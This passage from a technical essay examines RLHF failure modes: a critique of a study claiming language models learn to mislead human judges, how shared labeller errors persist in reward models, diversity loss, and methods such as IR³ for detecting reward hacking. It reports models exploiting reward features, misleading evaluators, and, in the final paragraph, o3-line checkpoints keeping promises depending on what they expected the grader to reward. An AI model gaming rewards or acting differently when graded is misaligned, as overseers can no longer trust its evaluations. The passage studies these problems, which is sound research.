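The experiment has serious flaws, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll show in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The original code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the stories. The story model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model could only score how plausible the argument sounded. In reruns with the original code, trained policies chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

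Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model, full stories and other small fixes. The reward rose as before, but this time accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. When they put the shortened stories back, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

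The human judges accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But in the story experiments, neither the policy nor the reward model could check the facts, so those results are weak evidence about training with adequate information. This limitation affects the programming result less, though its reward came from two simple tests chosen to imitate human checking, not from a learned reward model.

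### Why fresh labels can't cure a shared error

New comparisons can correct a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar answers, as long as the labellers judge those answers correctly. But suppose 60% of labellers, in the time they have, prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. As comparisons of these two answers accumulate, the Bradley-Terry gap approaches log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points in favour of the wrong one, and more labels only make the estimate of that gap more precise. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 58.

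Taking a majority vote makes the error more likely. If five labellers judge the pair independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. To correct the error, labellers need more time or more information, such as the source text or a full set of tests for a program.

### Lost variety

Preference training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT models with PPO policies on summarisation and instruction following, using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much these differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another.

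In evaluations by GPT-4, the PPO policies did better than the SFT models, including on prompts unlike those in training. But their answers to any one prompt were much less varied. Their answers to different prompts were also less varied, though the difference was smaller and appeared only on some measures. The loss of variety matters most to users who want several ideas, such as alternative plots for a story.

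The standard RLHF objective accounts for only part of this loss of variety. Its ideal policy keeps the original odds between two answers with equal rewards. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves the same for REINFORCE with a KL penalty, if training converges. The objective can therefore preserve the variety among equally rewarded answers but not increase it.

Training removes bad answers, which also makes the output less varied. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that researchers should separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers. For example, if a model divides its probability equally among eight answers, four of them right, and training leaves only the right ones, the number of different answers halves but no right answer is lost. Kirk and colleagues measured variety over all the answers,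 so some of the drop they found may be a harmless loss of wrong ones.

The reward model accounts for another part of the lost variety, because it rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. Suppose four equally good answers each start with a probability of 25%, and the reward model scores them 1.00, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20. At β = 0.05, their probabilities under the ideal policy are 1.5%, 4.1%, 11.2% and 83.1%. The exponential of the entropy, a common measure of variety, falls from 4 answers to 1.8. Real preferences can also reduce variety. If 55% of labellers prefer one style and 45% another, and the SFT model uses both equally, the ideal policy at this β uses the majority's style 98% of the time.

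The update rule can narrow the output even when rewards are exactly equal. Take a policy that gives answer A a probability of 60%, B 20% and C 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward J is 0.8. If each answer has its own adjustable score and the probabilities are the usual softmax of those scores, the exact policy gradient for answer i is

p_i · (r_i − J)

This is 0.12 for A and 0.04 for B. A's score rises three times as fast, so A pulls further ahead of B even though both are equally good. Training that converges with a KL penalty would bring their odds back to the original 3 to 1. Without the penalty, variety keeps declining, as *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward.

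*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence, which it says makes methods such as GRPO converge on a single kind of solution. This explanation holds only if the network can't match the ideal policy exactly, because otherwise both directions of the divergence have the same minimum. With a learned reward model, GRPO's division by the standard deviation should matter more, because it enlarges the small differences between good answers. RLOO should therefore preserve more variety than GRPO. Kirk and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained only with PPO.

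How much a stronger KL penalty helps with lost variety depends on the starting model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares KL penalties with a method that rehearses stored correct solutions, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Dr. GRPO and verifiable rewards. The table shows the results for the strongest penalty, β = 0.3. "Solved" means that at least one of eight attempts was right, and higher variety scores mean more varied correct answers.

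| Task | Method | Variety score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Rehearsal | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Rehearsal | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the starting model already had a variety score of 0.91, and the penalty preserved it with no downside. On MathIR, the penalty kept a little more variety but prevented most of the learning. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* proposes penalising changes only among the correct answers. This requires a way to tell which answers are correct, but a preference-trained reward model doesn't clearly separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

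### Sameness across models

Different developers' models may also give the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and described the results as two clusters, in which time is a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics it tested.

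Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that *Artificial Hivemind* used pairs of answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and such pairs naturally have little in common. When they instead used pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the original similarity threshold. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Nobody knows how unusual it is without a comparison with human writers.

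Changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so the models can still give alternatives they rarely offer by default. Both studies tested finished models, so they can't show how much of the sameness comes from preference training and how much from similar pretraining data.

### Finding exploited features

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had its own reward signals and training samples. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to find exploited features using only answers from the trained model and from the baseline model before RLHF.

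For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with several from the baseline, and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer. If ρ_i is answer i's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the baseline, the chance that answer i is the one to pick is

ρ_i / Σ_j ρ_j

For an ideal policy, ρ_i equals exp(R_i/β)/Z(x). Z(x) cancels, as in DPO, so the network's scores recover the reward up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. If training made one answer four times as likely and another half as likely, the odds between them are 8 to 1 and their scores differ by log 8, or about 2.1.

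A sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a vector as a combination of a few active features, then splits each score into contributions from separate features. Beigi and colleagues compare each feature's contribution on known examples of reward hacking with its usual contribution, and flag any feature more than two standard deviations above its average. For example, if a feature adds 0.2 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, but adds 0.8 on the hacked answers, they flag it because 0.8 is 2.4 standard deviations above average. They can then fine-tune the model on the recovered reward with the flagged features removed or penalized.

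The recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher, and the flagged features identified hacked answers with more than 90% precision. The repairs reduced the hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level.

The method needs examples of the fault in advance. Beigi and colleagues tested it on excessive length, needless refusals and a synthetic case of over-optimisation, all already known to researchers. They acknowledge that several different rewards can explain the same policy. Real policies also usually stop short of the ideal one that the formula assumes. The method can't detect a habit that is equally common in both models. For example, a comparison of GPT-5.5 with its own SFT model could miss a habit of mentioning goblins if it came from the SFT data.

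Other detection methods also have limits. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which detected flawed programs from a sabotaged model almost perfectly but did little better than chance on programs from their own PPO policy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common, but developers still have to decide which traits to look for.

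Behavioural tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it expects a grader to reward honesty. Zhong (2026), in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* ("Is your AI working or chasing points?"), describes OpenAI's experiments on model versions saved during reinforcement learning for its o3 line. Whether the later versions kept a promise depended heavily on what they had learned to believe the grader would reward.
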